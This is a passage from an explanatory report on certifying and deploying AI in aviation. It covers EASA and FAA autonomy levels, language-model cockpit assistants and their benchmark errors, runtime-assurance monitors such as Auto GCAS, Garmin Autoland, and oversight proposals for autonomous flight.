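| 2A | Acts, and may decide, under the user's direction | Can check every decision and stop every action | Sets up the route to the airport the captain chose |
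| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Can stop every action | Adjusts the route while the captain runs a checklist |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it after an alert, if safety requires | Diverts on its own, with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation | Diverts with nobody supervising |

The main change from Level 1 to Level 2 is that the system can select and carry out actions itself. At Level 3, the person can no longer intervene in everything. EASA expects accountability at Levels 1 and 2 to work as it does now, but says Level 3 will require new thinking about who is accountable for the outcome. A system's level depends on the most autonomous function it can perform, so a system that recommends a route and can also fly it is at Level 2 or above, even on flights where it only recommends.

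The complaint from pilots' associations about lists of options applies here too. EASA counts a system as Level 1B even if it shows only some of the possible options, so a system that left out the near runway would be classified at the same level as one that showed every airport.

### Limits on criticality

Aviation classifies how much harm a failure could do separately from the AI level. A Level 1A display, for example, has no authority but could still contribute to an overrun if it showed the wrong runway length. The scale for harm is the development assurance level, which runs from A to E for failures with catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effects.

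In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially reject AI components at levels A and B if they used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The highest level allowed is C for supervised learning and D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. Similar limits apply to air traffic control software. EASA explained that it had little operational experience to draw on and that developers lacked accepted ways to meet some of the objectives for the most critical systems.

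EASA also does not let developers justify a lower assurance level for an item inside an AI component by arguing that another item backs it up, although developers of conventional systems can sometimes do this.

A diversion adviser's level on the scale would depend on the consequences of its errors. Its developer might argue for level C on the ground that the captain would notice a bad ranking. The approval would then depend partly on the captain catching errors, so over-reliance on the adviser would weaken the safety case as well as the decision.

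EASA said in 2024 that it would revisit the limits as experience grew, but there is no clear sign that it has. EASA's public summary of its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, mentions no change. Neither does EASA's June 2026 announcement of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. Both texts are short and could easily have omitted a change, so this is only weak evidence that the 2024 limits still apply.

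### The state of the rules

The concept papers are guidance, and general rules are still in preparation. EASA has already applied the papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not fully cover.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment", which is a draft issued for comment. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey writes in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it focuses on AI-based assistance (EASA's Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA did not include the second proposal when it listed its recent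 work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026.

Proposed Issue 03 goes further than the 2025 proposal by covering Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August 2026. A joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, may supply some of the missing methods. In June 2026, ELISA's workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), listed the standard's planned publication date as the end of the year.

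### How the American approach differs

The FAA shares much of this position. It wants to begin with less critical functions, and it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It has deferred learning AI as a research problem. In 2024, the FAA estimated that regulators and industry might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

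The FAA sees less need than EASA for new regulation. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, with new methods for showing that a system meets them. It settles the details project by project in "issue papers", and planned to turn the lessons into more general policy papers from early 2026. It had set no date for the formal guidance that would follow. This approach lets the agency learn from real products, but a developer starting out knows less about what it will have to prove.

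The two agencies also differ on whether to call AI a co-pilot. EASA gives a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the pilot as an example of Level 2B. The FAA says that AI cannot be a co-pilot and objects to the term because it suggests that software fails as a person would and can carry responsibility. In its view, responsibility shifts to the system's designer when automation takes over a task from a person. Pilots' associations might welcome that as protection from blame, but it also weakens their argument from accountability.

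### Conditions that nobody listed

The obvious objection is that a domain can list only conditions that someone foresaw, so it leaves out the hard cases, which nobody foresaw. In the smoke emergency, the crew's only evidence was a smell, and the diversion adviser passed every check because the table had no line for smoke. Its designers could add that line and a button for the crew to press, but they would still be relying on having thought of everything else. EASA's safeguard is to have experts review the parameters, ranges and dependencies, but those experts may share the designers' blind spots. The FAA itself lists as a research question whether a designer can adequately describe the environment in which a system will operate.

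Regulators can reply that they only need to bound uncertainty, not remove it. EASA points out that aviation already does this with conventional equipment. Engineers rarely know the exact failure rate of a component, so they make cautious assumptions and leave a margin. For AI, EASA separates uncertainty from lack of knowledge, such as gaps in the data or a missing parameter, from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Better data and a better-defined domain reduce the first kind, but some randomness always remains, so the safety assessment has to allow for it.

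The effect of a missing parameter is harder to bound than that of sensor noise, but service records help. If reviewers examined 30,000 diversions and found none in which an unlisted condition had made the advice wrong, the rate of such cases would probably be below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that future diversions resemble past ones and that the reviewers would have recognised such a case. If the estimate is wrong, the limits on criticality cap the damage.

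Confining an adviser to declared conditions is a good argument that it is safe to install, because a crew that loses a Level 1 adviser can still divert as crews do today. The argument weakens as the system gains authority, and at Level 3B there is no person in the operation to take over. The restriction also does little for a crew that wants help with an unforeseen problem, since the safest thing the adviser can do then is withdraw.

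A declared domain does not settle conflicts between goals, such as reducing the risk of fire and reducing the risk of a runway overrun. The developer could build a weighting of these risks into the model, but testing the model against the domain would not show that the weighting was right.

Large language models fit this scheme badly, because much of their appeal is that nobody has to list in advance the situations they will face. EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet cover them. When a developer buys any model ready-made, EASA asks the developer to identify the functions the aircraft will not use and prepare to deactivate them. That is feasible for an image model that detects both aircraft and drones, but it is much less clear what deactivating unused functions would mean for a model that can discuss almost anything.

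## Why some developers expect general-purpose models to help

Some developers expect large language models to help in situations that a declared list of conditions leaves out because nobody thought of them. They argue that the models have learned from manuals, accident reports and physics texts, and can combine that knowledge in a situation nobody has written about. The diversion adviser described above could only rank airports on its declared parameters, whereas a language model could also suggest that an electrical fault and a brake fault have the same cause.

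In aviation, the case for general-purpose models comes mostly from university researchers and from firms that build products on other companies' models. Marc Schlichting, Vale Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LeRAAT* that existing cockpit systems keep an aircraft within safe limits but do not reproduce an experienced pilot's judgement of context. They say language models have a great deal of common-sense knowledge, including basic aviation principles and reasoning about cause and effect, but warn that the models are unreliable stores of fact. Their solution is to take the facts from documents and use the model for reasoning.

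It is less clear how well a model can learn flight physics from text. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict an aircraft's path and attitude, and *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell in highly dynamic phases of flight. This matters less for an assistant that advises on airports and checklists than for one that flies the aircraft.

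### How a cockpit assistant works

LeRAAT is a research prototype from Stanford University that connects a language model to the flight simulator X-Plane. The example aircraft is an Airbus A320neo. The system works in five steps:

1. The assistant stays in the background until the aircraft raises a master warning or master caution, or until a pilot asks for help.
2. A plug-in sends the flight data and all ECAM messages to a relay server, which sits between the simulator and the model. The server turns them into text and adds the runways and weather at nearby airports.
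3. The server searches the aircraft's manuals and other aviation documents for relevant passages.
4. It joins the passages to the flight data and sends everything to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an instruction to be concise.
5. The answer appears in a window in the simulated cockpit, where the pilot can ask further questions. The server keeps a record of the conversation so that the model can take earlier messages into account.

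The third step is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Beforehand, software splits the manuals into short, overlapping passages, and a second model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. During the flight, the same model converts the query into a vector **q**, and the server looks for the passages whose vectors **d** are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is

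similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. LeRAAT retrieves the ten best matches. This lets the model use an airline's private manuals without retraining, but the formula measures only similarity of meaning. Two passages on anti-skid faults, written for different versions of the brakes, would get almost the same score.

Some designs would use separate software to check the model's answer, for example by recalculating a landing distance from the manufacturer's tables. LeRAAT relies on restricted prompts and on the pilot, who makes the final decision.

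### The first evaluation by pilots

Schlichting and colleagues had three professional pilots fly two simulated emergencies with the system. In one, an A320neo flying from Miami to San Francisco developed a fuel imbalance. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked diversion airports by distance, runway length and weather. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to land despite weaker brakes and flight controls, on the grounds that more systems would probably fail if the flight continued.

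All three pilots valued the advice on airports. One, who flies the A320, said other systems lacked this synthesis of "where you are, where you can go, and for which reasons". The pilots also wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. They wanted it to have more data on runway directions and official notices about hazards and closures.

Pilots who followed the assistant's instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not. With only three pilots, this is very weak evidence, and a fast decision can be wrong. The evaluation gathered opinions and did not score the advice against a correct answer. It also did not include a case in which the assistant was badly wrong, so it can't show whether pilots would have noticed. Existing procedures already covered the scenarios fairly well. Crews have checklists for fuel leaks and hydraulic failures, although deciding whether to continue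 an approach takes judgement.

### The smoke emergency with an assistant

In the smoke emergency described earlier, an assistant like LeRAAT would do nothing at first, because a smell sets off no warning. It would start working only when the electrical bus failed and triggered an alert. The text sent to the model would include the dead bus, the two airports and, if it was showing, the anti-skid message, but it would not mention smoke. The search would probably return passages about the bus, the brakes and landing distances. The assistant might then rule out the near runway as too short without anti-skid, just as a rule-based system would.

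The captain then types that the crew can smell smoke but cannot find the source. The search should now return the smoke checklist. With this information, the model could suggest that one overheating component is causing the smell, the dead bus and the brake fault. It could also point out that the brakes may be sound and that the extra 27 minutes in the air may be the larger risk. A rule-based system could do this only if someone had written a rule for this combination.

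Whether the suggestion is right depends partly on whether the dead bus powers the anti-skid unit on this aircraft. The model can answer from the wiring description if it is among the ten retrieved passages. Otherwise, it may answer based on how airliners are usually wired. The two answers could look equally convincing, so the captain would need to see which page supported the claim.

The model could also calculate how likely an uncontrolled fire must be for the near airport to be the better choice. But the captain would have to specify how much worse such a fire is than an overrun, or the model would have to assume a figure.

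### Evidence from unfamiliar games

The best evidence that general-purpose models can handle new problems comes from outside aviation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. This resembles the knowledge level in Jens Rasmussen's scheme, where a person has no stored rule to follow.

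When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 environments without prior knowledge, while every leading model scored below 1%. Model scores then rose quickly.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | – |
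| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | 97.7% |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November sources are two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

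The percentages reflect how many actions the model needed compared with a human, not the share of games it solved. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1, where *h* is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed and *a* is the number the model needed. A model that completed every level but took 20% more actions than the human would score about 69%.

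In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one request to the next. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning. The size of the performance gap between the two setups for GPT-6 Astra suggests that a cockpit assistant could do much worse if it had to reconstruct its reasoning each time the pilot asked a question.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The model recorded each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. This makes it hard to argue that such models only match patterns from their training data.

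It is less certain how far the skill extends. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder describes a private test, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Underspecified emergencies often combine familiar faults in unfamiliar ways, so this result is worrying, though it predates the much stronger models of the autumn. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls that model impressive but considers its robustness unknown, and expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

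### How a cockpit differs from a game

A game player can find out what a button does by pressing it, and loses only a few points for a mistake. In the smoke emergency, cutting power to the suspect component to see what happens could disable the aircraft's anti-skid system. The assistant could try this in a simulation first, but only if the simulation included the fault.

Crews also have little time, but the amount varies. A crew choosing an airport usually has minutes, which may be enough for a model to search manuals and compare options. A crew responding to a stall or an imminent collision has seconds. In the simulated emergencies run by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13 rounds of reasoning and 51 tool calls, including readings and settings, per attempt. If each round took ten seconds, the 13 rounds would take more than two minutes.

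The games also follow fixed rules, and a player can trust what is on the screen. An aircraft's sensors may be faulty, and a model that reasons correctly from a false airspeed can still make a dangerous recommendation. A careful model would compare the airspeed with engine power, pitch and satellite position, as a pilot should, but it can do this only if it receives those data.

A model has some advantages in the cockpit, because the aircraft has detailed manuals, the basic goals are known, and the pilot can answer questions. But understanding what the pilot wants is a different skill from solving puzzles. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted it to do. A captain who asks whether the aircraft can stop on the near runway may want to know whether to go there.

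### What goes wrong, and the proposed remedies

*AeroCopilotBench* tests models on emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches while a hypothetical captain flies. An attempt succeeds only if the model reaches every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on 73 tasks, three times each, without giving them access to the emergency procedures.

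The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of attempts, but it got only 53.4% of the tasks right all three times. Across all the models, most failed attempts achieved the critical goals but missed something else. The electrical fire tasks were much harder. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on any of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a 46.7% success rate. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or later models, so these rates probably understate what current models can do.

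The reasons for the errors are more informative than the error rates. In one simulated electrical fire, a model left the standby battery armed, which kept the fire burning. The model checked the fire warning five times, including just before it ended the attempt, and the warning was on every time. The model reasoned that the warning might stay lit until a reset, and it opened the air vents and restored the power. This explanation was plausible, because warnings sometimes persist after a fault has gone, but the handbook requires the crew to be sure the fire is out before taking those steps.

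Some plausible mistakes recurred across models. Three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined closed the cowl flap, a panel that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, to starve an engine fire of air. The procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open it. All four opened the Cessna's vents at least once to clear smoke before the fire was out. General ability helped less on the 20 tasks from the four types of emergency where models commonly shared such reasons for their mistakes. Across the 12 models, a 10-point rise in overall success was associated with a rise of about 4 points on those tasks, compared with 12 points on the other 53.

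A developer would reply that the models had no handbook, and that retrieval is meant to supply one. That is a good answer for cases with a written procedure, but a weaker one for cases without, because the models must then fall back on the general knowledge that misled them here. A description of how the aircraft's systems work might still help, if the models reason from it instead of from what is usual on other aircraft.

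Developers can reduce the risk of retrieving the wrong procedure by restricting the search to one aircraft's documents. LeRAAT's design lets them swap in the manuals for each aircraft type. If a fault has its own warning message, the software could also look up the matching checklist directly and use the similarity search only for other faults.

Invented facts and confident errors are harder to prevent. Jeppesen ForeFlight, which sells navigation data and flight-planning software, uses this problem as a selling point. In its press release, published in Portuguese by Estado de Minas as *Jeppesen ForeFlight Revela Estratégia e Motor de IA Agêntica para a Indústria* (2026), its chief executive calls general AI confident but often wrong. The company's remedy is to base answers on certified data and check them against the industry's safety protocols. It claims that every result therefore has the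 certified accuracy of the data, but a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a certified runway length.

Developers could also ask several models the same question and check whether their answers agree. This would catch many random omissions, but not mistakes that several models share. Schlichting and colleagues plan to add a measure of confidence, which would help only if it were lower when the model was wrong.

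An assistant that depends on a remote model also needs a data link. *Enhancing flight deck decision support with distributed GenAI* (2025) proposes small models on board, each specialising in part of the work. This removes the need for the link, but the ARC-AGI-3 results come from the most capable models available, and small models may not handle new problems as well.

### Projects in the industry

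Airlines and suppliers have mostly begun with less ambitious uses. Lufthansa Group studied a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which EASA uses to explore new technology with companies. EASA (2025) included it among the case studies at its AI conference that August. Slides EASA presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation body, list troubleshooting support under aircraft maintenance, so the users are probably engineers on the ground, who have more time than a crew and can inspect a part before acting on the advice. Lufthansa Group has also explored using language models to make official notices to pilots machine-readable, which would help supply the data that LeRAAT's pilots found missing.

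Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI is meant for the cockpit. The company's brochure for partners and investors, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, promises crews a structured process "instead of improvisation". Pilots' associations, by contrast, regard improvisation as one of the main reasons to keep people in charge. The company says it has validated the system in an Airbus A350 simulator, but the brochure gives no results. In the brochure's example, the software guides a captain through each step of responding to smoke in the cockpit. The industry's smoke checklist already provides most of those steps, so a better test would be whether the software helps the captain choose between two runways.

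## Why some engineers want automation that can finish the flight

Pilots' associations, regulators and most developers of AI assistants rely on a person to take over when the software reaches its limits. Some engineers consider this the weakest part of the plan. The pilot has to take over at the worst moment, perhaps after hours of watching the aircraft fly itself, and work out what is wrong while the situation deteriorates. The pilot may also be unconscious. These engineers want a system that can reach a safe outcome on its own.

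Whatever has gone wrong, this kind of system falls back on a few actions that engineers have tested in advance, such as levelling the wings, climbing, or landing at a suitable airport. It does not have to solve the unfamiliar problem, and testing a short list of actions is much easier than testing a response to every possible emergency.

An incident over Arizona in May 2016 illustrates the case for automation that can take over from a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, an automatic system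 rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### How runtime assurance works

The F-16's system is an example of runtime assurance, in which simple, verified software supervises a controller that nobody has fully verified. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces to a 2001 publication by Sha. It runs through the same cycle many times a second:

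1. The primary controller requests a command, such as a steeper bank. This controller may be a learned model, complicated conventional software or a human pilot.
2. The runtime monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. Starting from that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre to its end.
4. If the simulated flight stays within every limit and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold, such as a level circle, the command goes through.
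5. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over at once.
6. The primary controller gets the aircraft back when the danger has passed or, in some designs, only after a person has reset the system.

The monitor accepts a command only if the backup would work from the aircraft's new position, so a safe way out already exists when the monitor rejects a later command.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. For an aircraft descending at *w* metres per second, the height it loses before it levels out is roughly

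*H* = *wt* + *w*²/(2*a*)

where *t* is the delay before the pull-up begins and *a* is the upward acceleration. Suppose a jet is descending at 150 metres per second, takes one second to roll its wings level, and then pulls 5 g. Gravity cancels 1 g, which leaves about 39 metres per second squared. The jet loses 150 metres during the roll and about 290 during the pull-up, or 440 in total. A pilot who took three more seconds to notice the problem and react would need another 450 metres.

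The monitor works the same way whatever is flying the jet and whatever has made it dive. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is attractive for learned models, whose behaviour engineers cannot trace back to requirements. However, Hobbs and colleagues do not treat runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

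### Safety limits on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that AI software first controlled it in late 2022 and flew it in a mock dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023. An older system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitors over 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that these protections kept every AI test no riskier than a normal F-16 flight.

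Lockheed Martin (2026) has since announced 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The arrangement lets engineers test learned models in the air, but it still ends with a person taking over, in this case a test pilot who expects to.

A newer system, Guardrails, can hold the aircraft inside its limits without handing it to anyone. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests on the X-62A in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly to the backup, Guardrails blends the two commands:

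command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin and *β* sets how quickly authority shifts as the margin shrinks. Far from a limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. If *λ* is 0.25, the aircraft follows three-quarters of the pilot's command and one-quarter of the backup's.

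A human pilot, not an AI, flew all 14 test points and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map. The g-force went slightly over its limit because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the simplified model. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them.

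In some of the tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. A monitor enforces only the limits on its list, so it has some of the same weakness as a declared operational design domain. The tests were demanding because the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits, but they did not include a damaged aircraft or failed sensors.

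### The F-16's record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014, saved the student pilot. It compares the predicted path of a pull-up with a digital map of the terrain, and acts when that path, plus a safety buffer, would meet the ground.

The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They did this because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that.

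To find out when a pull-up would seem unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. In the example above, 1.5 seconds adds 225 metres, so the system would act at about 665 metres.

DefenceTalk quotes an Air Force figure of 34 F-16 crashes into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. By May 2020, more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s had Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a sponsored article, credits the system with saving ten pilots in nine jets. There is no matching count of crashes it failed to prevent, but the reported saves are still good evidence because a jet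 that triggers a recovery is usually seconds from hitting the ground.

The record covers one danger, for which climbing away is nearly always right. The recovery also takes only a few seconds, after which the pilot resumes the flight. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers like this one from reversionary controllers, which take over and complete the remaining tasks. Finishing a flight requires a reversionary controller, which has to choose where to land.

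### Garmin Autoland and the Colorado landing

Garmin Autoland can finish the flight in some small aircraft. It selects an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. According to The Air Current, it can also start itself, for example after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, which automatically takes the aircraft down when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

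Garmin Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) identifies the aircraft as a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Its chief executive told CBS, according to *Flying*, that Autoland activated on its own once the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to *Good Morning America* (2025). The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

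The system's automated messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator said the pilots left the system engaged as a "conservative judgment". That seems reasonable after a loss of cabin pressure. Lack of oxygen can impair pilots' thinking without their noticing, so a crew that feels fine may not be fit to fly.

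The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test programme, but it is much weaker evidence that the system saved anyone. AIN (2025) reports that the King Air flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, an altitude at which pilots can normally manage without cabin pressure. This suggests that the rest of the aircraft was sound and that the crew could probably have landed it themselves.

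Human judgement was also involved, since the pilots had to decide whether to let the automation continue. The false report of incapacitation is a minor flaw by comparison, but it matters because controllers would treat an aircraft differently if they knew its pilots could still respond.

### Oversight at Level 3

A system that finishes a flight without a pilot's decision would fall under Level 3, which EASA covers in its proposed concept paper of June 2026. The details below come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. EASA's announcement and its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities describe Level 3 only in general terms. The proposal may have changed since the consultation.

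According to the post, EASA proposes two forms of oversight, both meant to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do.

Remote oversight brings back the problem these engineers set out to avoid, because it calls a person in late. A remote supervisor also cannot smell smoke or feel a vibration, and may have several aircraft to watch. EASA tells other authorities that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a clear and workable role. Approving a landing that the system could already complete would be easier for a supervisor than diagnosing the fault.

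Delegated oversight avoids the delay, but it depends on the second system being independent. *GURU* notes that in digital control systems for nuclear plants, the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For an aircraft, that might mean separate sensors and development teams, but both teams could still overlook the same situation. It is also unclear how software that imitates a person meets a requirement for human oversight.

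EASA's other new idea, according to the post, is to give systems credit for net safety benefit. Certification is normally based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a fixed floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. A reduction from level B to C would bring a system within EASA's 2024 limit for supervised learning.

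Suppose an automatic landing system would prevent 20 fatal accidents in ten million flights and cause two. Rejecting it because of those two would be perverse. But regulators rely partly on assurance work to know that the number is two and not 25, and the credit reduces that work.

The benefits can be hard to count as well. It is fairly easy to classify each F-16 recovery as a save, but not the Colorado landing. The post says EASA would also let developers run systems in "shadow operations" to collect data. This would presumably show what a system would have done on real flights, but serious emergencies are so rare that observing many could take years.

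### Where a tested default fails

The backup may not work on a damaged aircraft. Suppose the jet in the earlier example has a damaged wing and can pull only 3 g. It now needs about 720 metres to recover, but the system still starts the recovery at 665 metres, so the jet hits the ground. Hobbs and colleagues write that safety guarantees become invalid when the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, notes that recovery methods need a state from which recovery is possible and a controller that still works.

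False data can be even worse. If a navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers required it not to activate when a supporting subsystem has failed. This follows the rule of doing no harm, but it means the pilot can lose protection when several things go wrong at once, as they do in many underspecified situations.

Sometimes an aircraft has no safe default. A car can stop, and a helicopter may be able to land in a field, but an airliner has to keep moving. Circling is a good backup for an aircraft with enough fuel and no urgent problem. An aircraft that is on fire can reach safety only by landing, which depends on the runway, the weather and the brakes.

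A default can also endanger other people. An aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may climb into another aircraft's path. One solution is to combine the monitors so that the system accounts for both dangers before choosing a manoeuvre. A simpler design deals with the most urgent danger first, but Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this may break another limit. The problem grows with the number of aircraft. Controllers can clear a runway for one King Air, but if a satellite navigation failure sent 50 aircraft to the nearest airport at once, each might be following a default that would be safe only if the others were not there.

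Finally, a system may fly the aircraft well but to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles given faulty high-level commands. Monitoring the vehicle's safety was not enough to keep it on the correct mission, so the framework added a separate check on the commands. An aircraft could have a similar check on its destination, but someone would have to specify what makes a destination acceptable.

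### The smoke emergency with an automatic landing system

In the smoke emergency, a runtime monitor would probably detect no problem at first, because the airliner is flying level at a normal speed, high above the ground. If the crew chose the far airport, the whole 45-minute flight might stay within the monitor's limits even as a fire spread.

If the airliner had an automatic landing system and the captain switched it on, the system would need a rule for choosing the airport. Requiring enough runway for the worst case would send the aircraft, possibly on fire, to the far airport, while always picking the nearest runway would risk an overrun. Engineers could test both rules thousands of times in a simulator without learning which was right for this flight, because a simulator cannot supply the missing facts or the value judgement. The automatic landing might also need equipment powered by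 the dead electrical bus.

The case for automation is much stronger if smoke overcomes both pilots. Then nobody is left to compare the runways, and trying to land on either is far better than flying on until the fuel runs out.

Automation could also help while the pilots are still able to decide. Runtime assurance keeps a safe option available, and the same idea could apply to the diversion. If the two airports lie in roughly the same direction, the system could turn the aircraft toward the nearer one at once and show the captain how long both remain within reach. The crew could use that time to look for the source of the smoke and check the brakes before committing to a runway.

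## Whether a system can recognise that it is outside its training

Any plan that hands unfamiliar cases to a person or a simple backup controller needs a signal that the case is unfamiliar. A declared operational design domain provides that signal only for the conditions it lists. The pilots' associations' approach depends less on the signal than the other camps' approaches do, because a person would make every decision. But a captain choosing from a list of options still needs to know when the list is unreliable.

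### Unusual data, changed meanings and unclear goals

A case can be unfamiliar because the data look unlike anything in training, as when a landing camera films a runway half covered in volcanic ash. The data can also look ordinary but mean something new. In the smoke emergency, the training data might contain hundreds of dead electrical buses and hundreds of anti-skid faults, nearly all of them harmless. They are alarming on this flight because of the smell, which is not in the data. Sometimes the goal is unclear even though the facts are known, as when the captain must weigh the risk of fire against the risk of an overrun.

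Software that compares incoming data with its training data can detect unusual data. It is unlikely to detect that data means something different from what it meant in training, because the data itself looks normal. It also cannot detect that a goal is unclear, because no instrument reading can settle what the goal should be.

Most research deals with detecting unusual data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Nearly all the methods calculate a score for how unusual a case is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, but they differ in what they measure.

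### Distance, confidence and disagreement

One approach measures how far a new case **x** lies from the average training case **μ**. A common formula is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D* = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

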